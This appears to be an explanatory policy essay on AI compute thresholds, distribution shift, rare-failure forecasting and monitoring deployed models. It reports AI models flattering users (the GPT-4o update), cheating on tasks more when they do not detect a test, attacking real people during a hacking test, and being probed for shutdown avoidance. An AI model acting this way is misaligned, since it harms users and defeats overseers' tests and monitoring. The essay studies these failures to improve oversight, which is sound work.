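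Reasoning ability seems to transfer especially well from large models to small ones. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* reports that small models trained on the written reasoning of large ones, a form of distillation, often beat small models trained directly with reinforcement learning. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) also notes that, for models of up to 14 billion parameters, reinforcement learning typically does worse than distillation and costs much more.

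Most of a distilled student model's ability comes from its teacher's training, but the Commission leaves that training out of the student's total. It has a sensible reason, since otherwise every small model distilled from a large one would inherit a huge figure. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) describes distillation as separating what a deployed model can do from its original training run.

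Epoch AI points to a similar gap with reward models, separate models that score answers during reinforcement learning. Developers may generate millions of answers to train one, but the usual method of adding pre-training and post-training compute omits that work. Rules differ on whether to count the computation used to generate synthetic data, which accounted for about a quarter of the pre-training budget of Microsoft's phi-4. The EU counts it, while President Biden's order did not.

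Regulators could still know what to look for in a distilled model, because the ability has usually appeared first in a larger teacher model, which a threshold may have caught. But they would not automatically have authority over the distilled model, whose developer may be a different company in a different country.

Other kinds of reuse save less. In model expansion, a developer adds parameters to a trained model and continues training it instead of starting from scratch. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this saves 20% to 76% of the compute. A model that would take 2 × 10^25 FLOP from scratch would then take between 4.8 × 10^24 and 1.6 × 10^25, so it could fall on either side of the EU's threshold. They estimate that other reuse, including distillation, cuts compute by up to about tenfold.

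If general progress in algorithms cuts the compute needed sixfold a year, it would match the savings from expansion in one and a half to ten months, and the tenfold saving in 15 months. Reuse therefore brings forward the date at which a capability can be achieved with compute below a threshold by little more than a year at most. These estimates are rough, because Pistillo and Villalobos drew them from experiments that other researchers designed for different purposes. They support thresholds and offered the estimates so that regulators could adjust for the savings. But to adjust, a regulator must know how the developer built the model, which removes some of the simplicity that made counting operations attractive.

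### Anthropic's disclosure

Until late 2026, this case rested mostly on small models, benchmark comparisons and outside guesses about compute. On 4 December 2026, two of Anthropic's founders provided evidence from frontier models. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), and Sam McCandlish, its chief architect, posted about the same figures on X. They disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and that many took considerably less. Some of the models below that figure advanced the frontier.

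Kaplan attributes most of the growth in capabilities over the past few years to progress in algorithms, 机器之心 reports. He also thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in a single training run, even if it didn't limit the speed of its research.

If Anthropic has trained even one model above the American threshold of 10^26, the company counts as a frontier developer under the state laws, and its general duties apply. However, the laws require a transparency report only for each new model that meets the legal definition of a frontier model. A Claude model below the threshold doesn't meet it, even if it was the most capable model in the world when released. The EU's threshold is ten times lower and probably covers many of these models, though some trained with "considerably less" than 10^26 could fall below it too.

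The disclosure also undercuts a claim used to defend compute thresholds. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that leading language models "have consistently been those trained with the most compute". Our World in Data reports that the seven models with the highest estimated training compute all come from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google. None is Anthropic's, yet by Anthropic's own measurements its best released model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored slightly higher than OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The comparison somewhat favours Anthropic, which tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their publicly available form.

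Anthropic's disclosure gave no figure for any individual model and did not name the models below 10^26. "Most" may include small models that nobody expected to come near that threshold, so nearly all the evidence that it misses capable models comes from the mention of frontier-advancing models. The disclosure also did not explain how the company counted compute. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, cites a later clarification from McCandlish that the totals include reinforcement learning and other post-training. It is unclear whether they also include the compute used to generate synthetic data or train a teacher model, and a distilled model's total could be small only because its teacher's was large.

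In the same discussion, Vladimir Nesov, who estimates training compute from public information, pointed out that the wording doesn't rule out Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, being above 10^26 operations. Nesov had guessed about 3 × 10^26 for the Opus 4 models and now suspects about a quarter of that. Half of the correction comes from assuming fewer chips, and half from assuming a more precise number format, in which each chip completes fewer operations per second. Operations are counted the same way whatever their precision, so changing the format can change the total without changing the model much.

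That revision also matters for oversight, because a regulator without access to company or cloud records would have put some Claude models on the wrong side of the compute threshold. Kaplan and McCandlish wrote that outsiders usually overestimate Anthropic's compute, and about half of the notable models in Epoch AI's database have no compute figure.

### Why compute still matters

Kaplan nevertheless calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Finding a better algorithm that lets a company train a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP may take many times that amount of compute.

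Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple formula for this, in which the rate of progress in software is proportional to:

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

With the same labour, ten times the compute would make progress about 2.8 times as fast. This figure depends on assumed exponents, although Tadepalli argues that the main result does not. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had attributed 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI itself. After accounting for the growth in research compute, Tadepalli puts AI's share below half and concludes that this favours regulating research compute. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how they divide their compute among different uses. Both ideas concern a company's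 total compute, whereas existing thresholds apply to individual models.

Defenders of the thresholds also have a more direct answer, which is that lawmakers can lower a threshold if a capability needs less compute each year. California's law dates from the end of September 2025. If the compute needed falls sixfold a year, a capability that took 10^26 operations then would take about 1.2 × 10^25 in December 2026. That is close to the 10^25 threshold that Anthropic has been proposing since June.

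California considered putting such an adjustment into law. A May 2024 draft of SB 1047, the bill Newsom later vetoed, also covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. The legislature removed that clause before passing the bill. The clause would have kept up with better algorithms automatically, but a developer could not have known from a count of operations alone whether the law applied.

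Repeatedly lowering the threshold causes problems fairly soon. The EU adopted its 10^25 threshold in June 2024. If the compute needed for a given level of ability falls sixfold each year, the equivalent threshold two and a half years later would be about 1.2 × 10^23, close to the figure that the Commission uses as a sign that a model is general-purpose at all. At Heim and Koessler's prices, such a run costs less than $100,000, so the strictest duties in the Act would reach start-ups and university groups, which a compute threshold is supposed to spare. A regulator could reasonably decline to lower the threshold that far if several years of use had shown that a 2024 level of ability was tolerable, but it would need evidence other than training compute to establish that.

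Epoch AI adds that periodic updates to the threshold would be enough only if pre-training algorithms were the only thing changing. A lower threshold would catch more of the models that reach the frontier with less computation, and the Claude disclosure is a good reason to adopt one. But it would do little to distinguish two models with the same total training compute and very different post-training, and it would not account for a user who gives a finished model twenty times as many tokens to work with. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* accepts that thresholds are "often imperfect but necessary tools", but it asks lawmakers to prepare to replace the measure as well as change the number.

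## Why some failures appear only after release

Even a perfect measure of a model's capabilities would leave out who uses the model and for what. In September 2026 Anthropic released one model in two versions. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.1, which blocks some requests about biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards in those fields, and only vetted people and organisations get direct access to it, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair. Both versions took the same training compute, so they fall on the same side of every compute threshold, but an attacker could do more with Mythos 5.1.

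Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that, with a few exceptions, nobody can tell whether a model is safe by examining the model alone. One of their examples is phishing, in which a criminal's email persuades someone to open a harmful link or attachment. The email can look like any other message about an urgent deadline. The danger is in the linked page, which the model never receives, so the only way to stop a model from writing phishing emails is to make it refuse to write emails. Narayanan and Kapoor think this limits what compute thresholds can achieve, and wrote that policymakers had settled on a threshold of 10^26 operations "rather arbitrarily".

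Their essay is mainly about misuse, and they consider the argument weaker for accidents and bias. They also allow exceptions such as sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used. A reply from May 2024, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, accepts that many safeguards belong outside the model but objects to blanket statements that rule out intervening in the model itself.

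Biology now fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument less well than it did in 2024, when they pointed out that information on creating pathogens was already online and that the hard part was the laboratory work. By September 2026, Anthropic had judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. That ability is a property of the model, and it matters a great deal even though the harm still depends on who uses it.

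In *Safe beyond sale*, a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, Stein and Dunlop (2024) argue that developers cannot reliably foresee many harms before people inside or outside the company start using a model. A model may perform differently once someone connects it to a web browser, and two AI systems may interact in ways that neither developer planned for. Testing a model on school exam questions reveals little about its effects on society. Stein and Dunlop want AI regulators to keep monitoring a product's effects on the population after it goes on sale, as drug regulators do. They admit that such oversight has a mixed record. For instance, investigating accidents has sharply reduced transport deaths, but only in high-income countries.

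### Distribution shift

A failure rate measured in tests applies only to conditions like those of the tests. Distribution shift occurs when the inputs or conditions in use differ from those in training and testing. In the simplest case, only the mix of inputs changes.

Suppose a chatbot gives a harmful answer in 0.1% of ordinary conversations and in 5% of long, emotional ones. The developer assumes such conversations are unusual, so it makes long, emotional conversations 1% of its tests. After release, people start confiding in the chatbot, and these conversations grow to 20% of use.

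| Type of conversation | Failure rate | Share of tests | Share of use | Contribution to failures in tests | Contribution to failures in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.1% | 99% | 80% | 0.099% | 0.08% |
| Long and emotional | 5% | 1% | 20% | 0.05% | 1.00% |
| All conversations | | 100% | 100% | 0.15% | 1.08% |

The overall failure rate rises about sevenfold, although nobody has changed the model and its training compute is exactly what it was.

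A developer that knows how the mix has changed can correct its old test results by reweighting them:

failure rate in use = average over all tests of [q(x) / p(x)] × f(x)

Here p(x) is the share of tests that are of type x, q(x) is the share of use that is of type x, and f(x) is 1 if the model failed the test and 0 if it passed. Each long, emotional test conversation gets a weight of 20% / 1% = 20, and each ordinary one gets 80% / 99%, or about 0.81. The weighted test results give the correct figure of 1.08% without any new tests. But the developer needs to know q(x), which it can learn only from people's use of the model.

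The formula is less helpful when the tests include few examples of a type of conversation that turns out to be common after release. Out of 10,000 test conversations, 100 would be long and emotional, and about five of those would fail. Five failures in 100 are consistent with a true rate of about 1.6% to 11% (95% confidence interval). Even if the developer knew the exact failure rate for other conversations, its estimate of the overall failure rate after release would range from about 0.4% to 2.3%.

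It can't be used for inputs that the developer never tested, because p(x) is then zero and the calculation would divide by zero. Suppose 2% of use is of a kind missing from the tests, such as conversations in an untested language, and the rest is as before. The overall failure rate could be anything from 1.06%, if the model never fails in the new language, to 3.06%, if it always fails. More tests of the old kind would not narrow that range.

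Reweighting also assumes that the model still fails on each type of input as often as it did in the tests. This assumption fails if the right answer changes. In 2024, a chatbot was correct if it told an American developer to notify the federal government of a training run above 10^26 operations. That answer became wrong in January 2025, when President Trump revoked the executive order behind the requirement. The assumption can also fail if the categories are too broad. If people who used to talk about exam stress start talking about suicide, their conversations still count as long and emotional, but there is no reason to expect the failure rate to stay at 5%.

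Users also adapt to the model, so its behaviour changes the inputs it gets later. Someone who gets a refusal rewords the request, and someone who gets a comforting answer comes back with a more personal problem. A developer may then train the next version on users' reactions, so those reactions change the model in turn. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, summarises three workshops and a literature review on monitoring AI in use. It lists insufficient research on these feedback loops among the gaps, and detecting drift, or gradual change in performance, among the practical barriers.

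### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025, and had to withdraw it after a loop of this kind went wrong. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company had checked before the release.

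| Check before release | What it covered | What happened with this update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed sets of questions on mathematics, programming, chat and personality | Results generally looked good, but no release test tracked sycophancy |
| Expert testing | Experienced staff talking with the model | Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but sycophancy was not on their list |
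| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, and answers on subjects such as suicide | The tests that could block a release were not aimed at flattery |
| A/B test | Ratings and usage from a small number of real users | The users seemed to like the model |

The update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One added a reward during reinforcement learning for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier statement, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time (quoted in Willison, 2025).

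The A/B test could not correct this mistake because it relied on the same kind of evidence. Users' approval had helped to make the model sycophantic, and OpenAI then treated that approval as a reason to release it. A larger test would probably have added to the false reassurance, since the problem was not a sample that was too small or had the wrong mix of conversations. Monitoring after release would have the same problem if the developer only counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

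OpenAI monitored early use and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear that something was wrong. The company began restoring the previous version the next day. Three days of use had revealed a problem that all the earlier checks had let through, which is good evidence for continuing oversight after release. It is weaker evidence that the problem could have been found only through use, because OpenAI's published principles for its models already discouraged sycophancy, and a test for it, which the company decided to add afterwards, might well have stopped the update.

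But OpenAI had a reason for not prioritizing the subject. It wrote that people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much a year earlier. The mix of conversations had changed between one round of updates and the next, as in the worked example. Flattery matters more when a user is deciding whether to leave a marriage than when they want help with a spreadsheet. Training compute would not have alerted a regulator either, because it does not show what a round of post-training has changed.

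### Failures too rare for tests to find

Sycophancy was common enough for people to notice within days. Other failures are so rare that a developer can run thousands of tests without seeing one. Suppose a model passes 10,000 independent tests without a single failure. If its true failure rate is r, the chance of such a clean result is:

(1 − r)^10,000

If a model passes 10,000 tests without a failure, the developer can be 95% confident that its failure rate is no higher than about 3 in 10,000, because a model with a higher rate would have less than a 5% chance of passing them all. At a billion requests a day, that rate would mean 300,000 failures every day. The true number may be far lower, or even zero, but the tests cannot establish that. To be equally confident of no more than one failure a day, the developer would need about three billion tests without a failure. The tests would also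 need to be independent and resemble real use, and 10,000 rewordings of one question would meet neither condition.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Anthropic, look for a way to learn more from a small number of tests. A model does not always give the same answer to the same request. It might refuse a request for instructions to make chlorine gas 999 times and give a useful answer once. An ordinary test would probably record a pass. Jones and colleagues instead estimate the request's "elicitation probability", the chance that it produces the harmful answer, which here is 0.1%.

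The researchers then look at how the highest elicitation probability grows with the number of requests. As people send more requests, it becomes more likely that one will be unusually good at getting past the safeguards. The researchers convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and find that the highest scores rise roughly in a straight line with log n, where n is the number of requests. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the number of requests expected after release. The method comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers and insurers use to estimate events such as the worst flood in a century.

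Suppose a developer finds that the most dangerous of 100 requests typically has a 0.001% chance of eliciting harmful behavior, and the most dangerous of 1,000 typically has a 0.1% chance.

| Number of requests | −log₁₀ p for the most dangerous request | Its elicitation probability | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 0.001% | Test |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.1% | Test |
| 10,000 | 1.8 | 1.6% | Forecast |
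| 100,000 | 1.08 | 8.3% | Forecast |

On a straight line of this kind, each tenfold increase in requests multiplies −log₁₀ p by the same factor, here 0.6. Even if the developer saw no harmful answers in its tests, it can forecast that 100,000 requests will include one that produces a harmful answer about one in every twelve times it is sent.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written requests for each. They made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 requests and compared them with results from samples of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast for the most dangerous request was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 requests to forecast for 90,000. The average error was about a factor of 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off.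 A forecast that is too low gives the developer false confidence. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, or of a keyword in it, because the researchers could calculate that with little compute. In a smaller experiment, they sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a keyword for the substance. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the most dangerous request would succeed more than half the time. They also tried it on 100,000 sets of standing instructions, to forecast when a model would choose to seek power or avoid being switched off. Those forecasts were off by about five percentage points on average, but the model was answering multiple-choice questions, and its answers may be a poor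 guide to what it would do as an agent.

A model can also be risky when no single request is. If people send a million different requests and each has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is:

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%

A tester who tried any one of those requests a thousand times would almost certainly conclude that it was harmless.

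These forecasts close only part of the gap between testing and use. Jones and colleagues tested them on samples up to about a thousand times as large as the original, but going from 1,000 test requests to a billion real ones means extrapolating by a factor of a million. They think the trend would continue, but checking would cost too much. They also drew the small and large samples from the same source, so they did not study distribution shift, and they note that real attackers change their requests in response to the model. Forecasting also requires choosing in advance which behaviour to forecast. In April 2025 OpenAI could not have forecast how often its update would produce sycophancy, because none of its release tests measured it.

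### Models that recognise tests

Both reweighting and forecasting assume that a model treats a test like any other request. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, undermines that assumption. The UK institute AISI published new measurements on 2 December in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In one test of a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). However, a model can consider that possibility and still behave as it otherwise would.

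Anthropic has tried to measure how often a model's awareness of being tested affects its behavior. In its audits, an investigator uses tools that read the model's internal states, and a judge scores how strongly those states show the model treating the situation as a test. A score of 6 or more out of 10 means the awareness appears to have shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 reached that score, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier Claude models. cheema objects that Anthropic hardly estimates which way the choices changed, or by how much. Without those estimates, a reader cannot tell whether to adjust the company's safety results slightly or distrust them altogether.

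A small experiment with Claude Fable 5.2 suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the model a task with a tempting way to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous model, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. peralice spent a couple of days on this work, calls it very tentative and reports the comparison for only one task. The added line also told the model outright that it was being tested, which is different from the model working that out for itself.

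Still, the numbers are useful for seeing how badly a test could mislead. Suppose a model cheats 7% of the time when it suspects a test and 34% of the time when it doesn't, and that it is suspicious in 96% of test runs. The developer would measure:

0.96 × 7% + 0.04 × 34% ≈ 8%

If the model were never suspicious in real use, the true rate would be 34%, more than four times as high. Only 40 of every 1,000 test runs would contain any information about that rate. The developer might not be able to identify those runs, because a model does not always write its suspicions down.

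Models also make the opposite mistake and treat real situations as tests. In July 2026, during one of AISI's hacking tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models, and recommend that testers take bad behaviour seriously even when a model's reasoning suggests it thought nothing was real.

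Evaluation awareness is probably the best reason to keep monitoring a model after release, because it affects good tests as well as careless ones. A developer can fix a known gap in its test questions, but if a model behaves well because it detects signs of a test, adding more questions will only produce more good behaviour. Records of real use show what the model did, whether or not it detected such signs.

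### Testing on real conversations

Developers can still make their tests much more like real use. Jones and colleagues suggest building test sets from people's past requests, or running a small trial with real users. With stored conversations, a developer can remove an old model's reply and have the new model answer instead. If 20% of recent conversations are long and emotional, a test set of 10,000 drawn from them would include about 2,000 of that kind. If the new model failed in 5% of those, the developer would see about 100 failures instead of five, and could estimate the failure rate to within about one percentage point. A test made of real people's messages should also be harder for a model to recognise.

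Developers already test models in conversations of several turns, as well as on short, isolated questions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports the results of such conversations by subject. The new model did better than Claude Opus 5 on biological weapons, worse on surveillance and influence operations, and about equally well on mental health. Whether that makes it safer overall depends partly on how many people ask about each subject, which the tests can't measure.

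Replaying conversations also has limits. The user's messages in a replay were written in response to the old model. If the new model is more flattering, a real user might have said something quite different by the tenth message, and a replay can't show where that conversation would have gone. Replaying the work of an agent that sends emails or changes files is even harder, because the developer would have to simulate everything the agent touched. Old conversations also don't cover the new uses people will find for a model with new abilities.

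A developer can only replay conversations it has collected from people using an earlier model, so the best tests before a release depend on monitoring the previous one. A new company has no such records, and a company that publishes open-weight models does not see most of the conversations people have with them. Better testing is a good reason not to rely on monitoring alone, but it does not show that developers could do without monitoring.

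### When monitoring comes too late

A more serious objection is that some harm is irreversible. The number of failures before anyone stops a faulty model is roughly:

failure rate × requests per day × days until the developer fixes it

A model that fails on 3 in 10,000 requests and receives a billion requests a day would fail 1.2 million times during a four-day delay. The world can tolerate that many bad recipes while the developer works on a fix, but if a single failure helps someone start an epidemic, the fix comes too late to prevent it. Heim and Koessler rejected harm as a first filter for the same reason.

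The comparison with drugs and other products also has critics. Korzekwa (2023), in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, wrote that many policy proposals fail to confront the technical and strategic realities of creating powerful AI safely. Unlike a drug in a locked laboratory, an AI agent can do damage while its developer is still testing it. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks are now emerging earlier, during development. AISI saw this in its own July incident, one of several in 2026 in which agents did things during tests that their operators had not intended. After companies disclosed such incidents, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low".

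Those who favour oversight after release still support testing. Narayanan and Kapoor want attack tests to give early warning of what criminals will soon be able to do, so that others have time to strengthen defences such as email filters. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* treats audits before release, monitoring during use and the investigation of incidents as parts of the same job. Monitoring can also begin before release. Stein and Dunlop extend it to use inside the developer's company, and AISI now monitors its own tests while they are running. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute made this change, and tightened controls on internet access, before resuming most of the work it had paused.

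Developers can also release a model gradually. If a failure happens once in a million requests, a model that handles a billion requests a day will produce about 1,000 failures a day. If the developer first sends it only 1% of those requests, it will produce about ten, which is enough to notice and does a hundredth of the damage. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would in some cases add a trial phase for volunteers before a full launch. But its A/B test was already a kind of gradual release, and it missed the problem because it didn't measure sycophancy.

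Monitoring for the worst harms is most useful if it detects warning signs before the first failure. Jones and colleagues propose using elicitation probabilities for this. A developer could keep estimating them for incoming requests, and might see the highest one rise from one in a million to one in a thousand while the model was still refusing. The developer could then forecast how much longer the model could stay in use at low risk. Using requests from actual use would also reduce the problem of distribution shift.

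Monitoring after release works for risks that build up through many requests to a model on the developer's own servers. It does not help with an open-weight or stolen model, because the developer no longer sees the requests. It also does not help with an agent that causes a disaster the first time a certain situation arises. In those cases, the precautions have to be in place before release, and sometimes before testing. This is the strongest remaining argument for a filter such as training compute.

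## Whether monitoring can detect failures in deployed models

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can usually record users' questions and the model's answers, but it will mostly find the failures it looks for. Early in 2025, ChatGPT offered to help some users talk to spirits or plan a suicide. OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation.

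### NIST's survey of monitoring

Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) wrote *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4) for a centre within NIST. They asked people who monitor deployed AI systems what they find difficult about it. The centre held three online workshops in April and May 2025, for 33 federal staff, 26 outside experts and a mixed group of 157 from companies, universities and testing organisations. The researchers also collected 87 papers, and sorted excerpts from the papers and workshop notes into six categories of monitoring.

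| Category | Question | Some of the difficulties |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | No trusted set of correct answers to compare with; drift is hard to detect |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Logs are scattered across many machines |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and are its outputs good? | Developers know little about who users are, what they intend and how use changes them |
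| Security | Is the system secure against attack and misuse? | Models may behave differently when monitored |
| Compliance | Does the system follow laws and rules? | Few organisations track breaches of their terms of service |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | No settled measures of benefit; effects of open-weight models are hard to trace |

Other problems affect all six categories. Monitoring has no agreed standards, it is expensive, and few people are qualified to do it. Companies also share little information. A developer may not know how another company's customers use the developer's model unless that company monitors them and passes on what it learns. Workshop participants said that companies have little incentive to disclose facts that make them look bad.

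The report collects opinions and does not measure how often monitoring fails. Its literature search ended in June 2025, so it predates most of the tools now in use. Its comparison of workshop comments with papers is still informative. Human factors took up a larger share of the comments, and security a larger share of the papers. Rao and colleagues think this could mean researchers have neglected human factors.

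### Inputs

The simplest thing to monitor is what people ask. If long, emotional conversations grow from 1% of use to 20%, anyone who counts them will notice. Smaller changes call for a statistical test. The developer sorts a sample of conversations from a reference period into categories, does the same with a recent sample, and calculates for each category:

z = (p₂ − p₁) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

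Here p₁ and p₂ are the category's shares of the old and new samples, n₁ and n₂ are the sample sizes, and p is the category's share of both samples combined. If people's use has not changed, z falls outside the range from −2 to 2 only about 5% of the time. Suppose a category grows from 1.0% to 1.2% of conversations. With 100,000 conversations in each sample, z is about 4.3, which is very unlikely to be chance. With 1,000 in each, z is about 0.4, so the developer can't distinguish the growth from chance.

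A very large developer has the opposite problem. With 100 million conversations in each sample, a rise from 1.000% to 1.005% gives a z-score of about 3.5, although the change is probably too small to matter. If the developer tests 1,000 categories every week, it will also get about 50 false alarms a week when nothing has changed. Such a developer therefore has to decide beforehand how big a change deserves attention. Participants in NIST's workshops asked for "deviation thresholds" of this kind.

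The same test works on outputs, such as the share of requests a model refuses. But it detects only change, and a change may be harmless. Someone has to judge the model's answers to find out whether it is failing more often. Dolin and colleagues, quoted by Rao and colleagues, describe such judgements as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable".

A drift test of this kind also needs categories, and a new kind of use may not fit any of them. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a tool that Anthropic built to find patterns nobody had thought to look for:

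1. A model reads each conversation and writes a short description of it, such as what the user wanted, leaving out private details.
2. The tool converts each description into a list of numbers, chosen so that similar descriptions get similar numbers, and uses a standard algorithm called k-means to group the ones that are close together.
3. It discards groups with too few conversations or too few accounts. For each remaining group, a model reads a sample and writes a title and a summary, again without private details.
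4. A model checks the summaries and removes any group whose summary still contains private information. The tool arranges the rest in a hierarchy, from broad subjects to narrow ones, which staff can browse.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations whose subjects they already knew. It put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Real conversations may be harder to sort, but in actual use Clio has uncovered a network of automated accounts using the free version of Claude to write spam for search engines. Coordinated misuse of this kind can be impossible to detect from any single conversation.

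Clio is much less suited to rare failures. A run on 100,000 conversations costs about $49. If one conversation in 100,000 is harmful, that run will include about one, and Clio will discard it because a single conversation can't form a group. At the same price per conversation, a run on 100 million would cost about $49,000 and include about 1,000 harmful ones. Clio would group these together only if they resembled each other more than they resembled harmless conversations.

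### Outputs

One way to monitor a model's answers is to send it the same questions after every update. Comparing the results question by question is more sensitive than comparing two overall scores. Suppose a developer asks 1,000 questions, and the new version fails 30 that the old one passed but passes 10 that the old one failed. The score falls by only two percentage points. But if the update had made no difference, the 40 changed results should have split about evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would happen by chance about 0.2% of the time.

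OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that, on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, the share of acceptable answers rose from 77% to 91% after an update to GPT-5. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that the company built such test sets to be hard and that their error rates do not represent ordinary use, so the remaining 9% is not the rate at which ChatGPT fails suicidal users. Repeating a fixed test set can reveal changes in a model but not in its users.

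To find failures in actual conversations, developers use classifiers, which are programs that label each conversation or message as harmful or harmless. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) describes classifiers that check text, images and audio in real time, combined with human review. But harmful conversations are very rare, so even an excellent classifier produces mostly false alarms.

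Suppose that 1,000 of 100 million conversations are harmful, and that a classifier flags 95% of the harmful conversations (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 99.9% of the harmless ones (its specificity). It will flag 950 harmful conversations and about 100,000 harmless ones (0.1% of 99,999,000), so fewer than one flag in a hundred will be correct.

The developer can have people or a more capable model check the flagged conversations again. In the table, this second check keeps the flag on 90% of the harmful conversations it receives.

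| Checks | Harmful conversations still flagged | Harmless conversations still flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier only | 950 | 100,000 | 0.9% |
| Second check removes 90% of false alarms | 855 | 10,000 | 8% |
| Second check removes 99% of false alarms | 855 | 1,000 | 46% |

If these are one day's conversations and a human reviewer needs five minutes for each, reviewing everything the classifier flags would take more than 1,000 people working eight-hour days. If a good automated second check filtered the flags first, about 20 people could review the rest.

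The second check drops some harmful conversations that the classifier caught, and it cannot recover any that the classifier missed. In this example, the two checks together miss 145 of the 1,000 harmful conversations. To remove false alarms, the second check also has to make different mistakes from the first. If the classifier and the second model both flag crime novels as threats, most of the false alarms will remain.

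When OpenAI detects a user planning to harm others, a small trained team reads the conversation and can ban the account, according to the company's *Helping people when they need it most*. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing content among millions of messages. Detection also does little good if nobody receives the warning, and *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report that found such a failure.

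The example assumes that the developer knows the classifier's sensitivity, which is hard to measure in practice. The 50 harmful conversations that the classifier missed are among nearly 100 million that it did not flag, so reviewers sampling those at random would have to read about two million to find one. Developers therefore tend to measure classifiers on test sets with many more harmful examples than real use contains. If half of the conversations in a test set were harmful, 99.9% of the same classifier's flags would be correct, compared with 0.9% in the example.

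People also disagree about what counts as a failure. When OpenAI asked clinicians to judge ChatGPT's answers in serious mental health conversations, the clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time. If half of the answers were bad, two people guessing at random would agree 50% of the time. These were hard cases, and clinicians would presumably agree more often about obvious failures. But for borderline cases, a developer has no settled set of correct answers to check its classifier against.

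### Actions taken with tools

Some of a model's actions are easier to judge than its words. If an agent deletes a file or sends a payment, there is usually a record of it, and nobody has to interpret tone. But the developer might have the model's instructions, while a cloud company has the log of the program it ran and a customer has the database that the program changed. To reconstruct what happened, someone needs access to all of these records and has to match them. Rao and colleagues found that this gets harder when several agents work together, because communication delays make it impossible to record all their states at the same moment.

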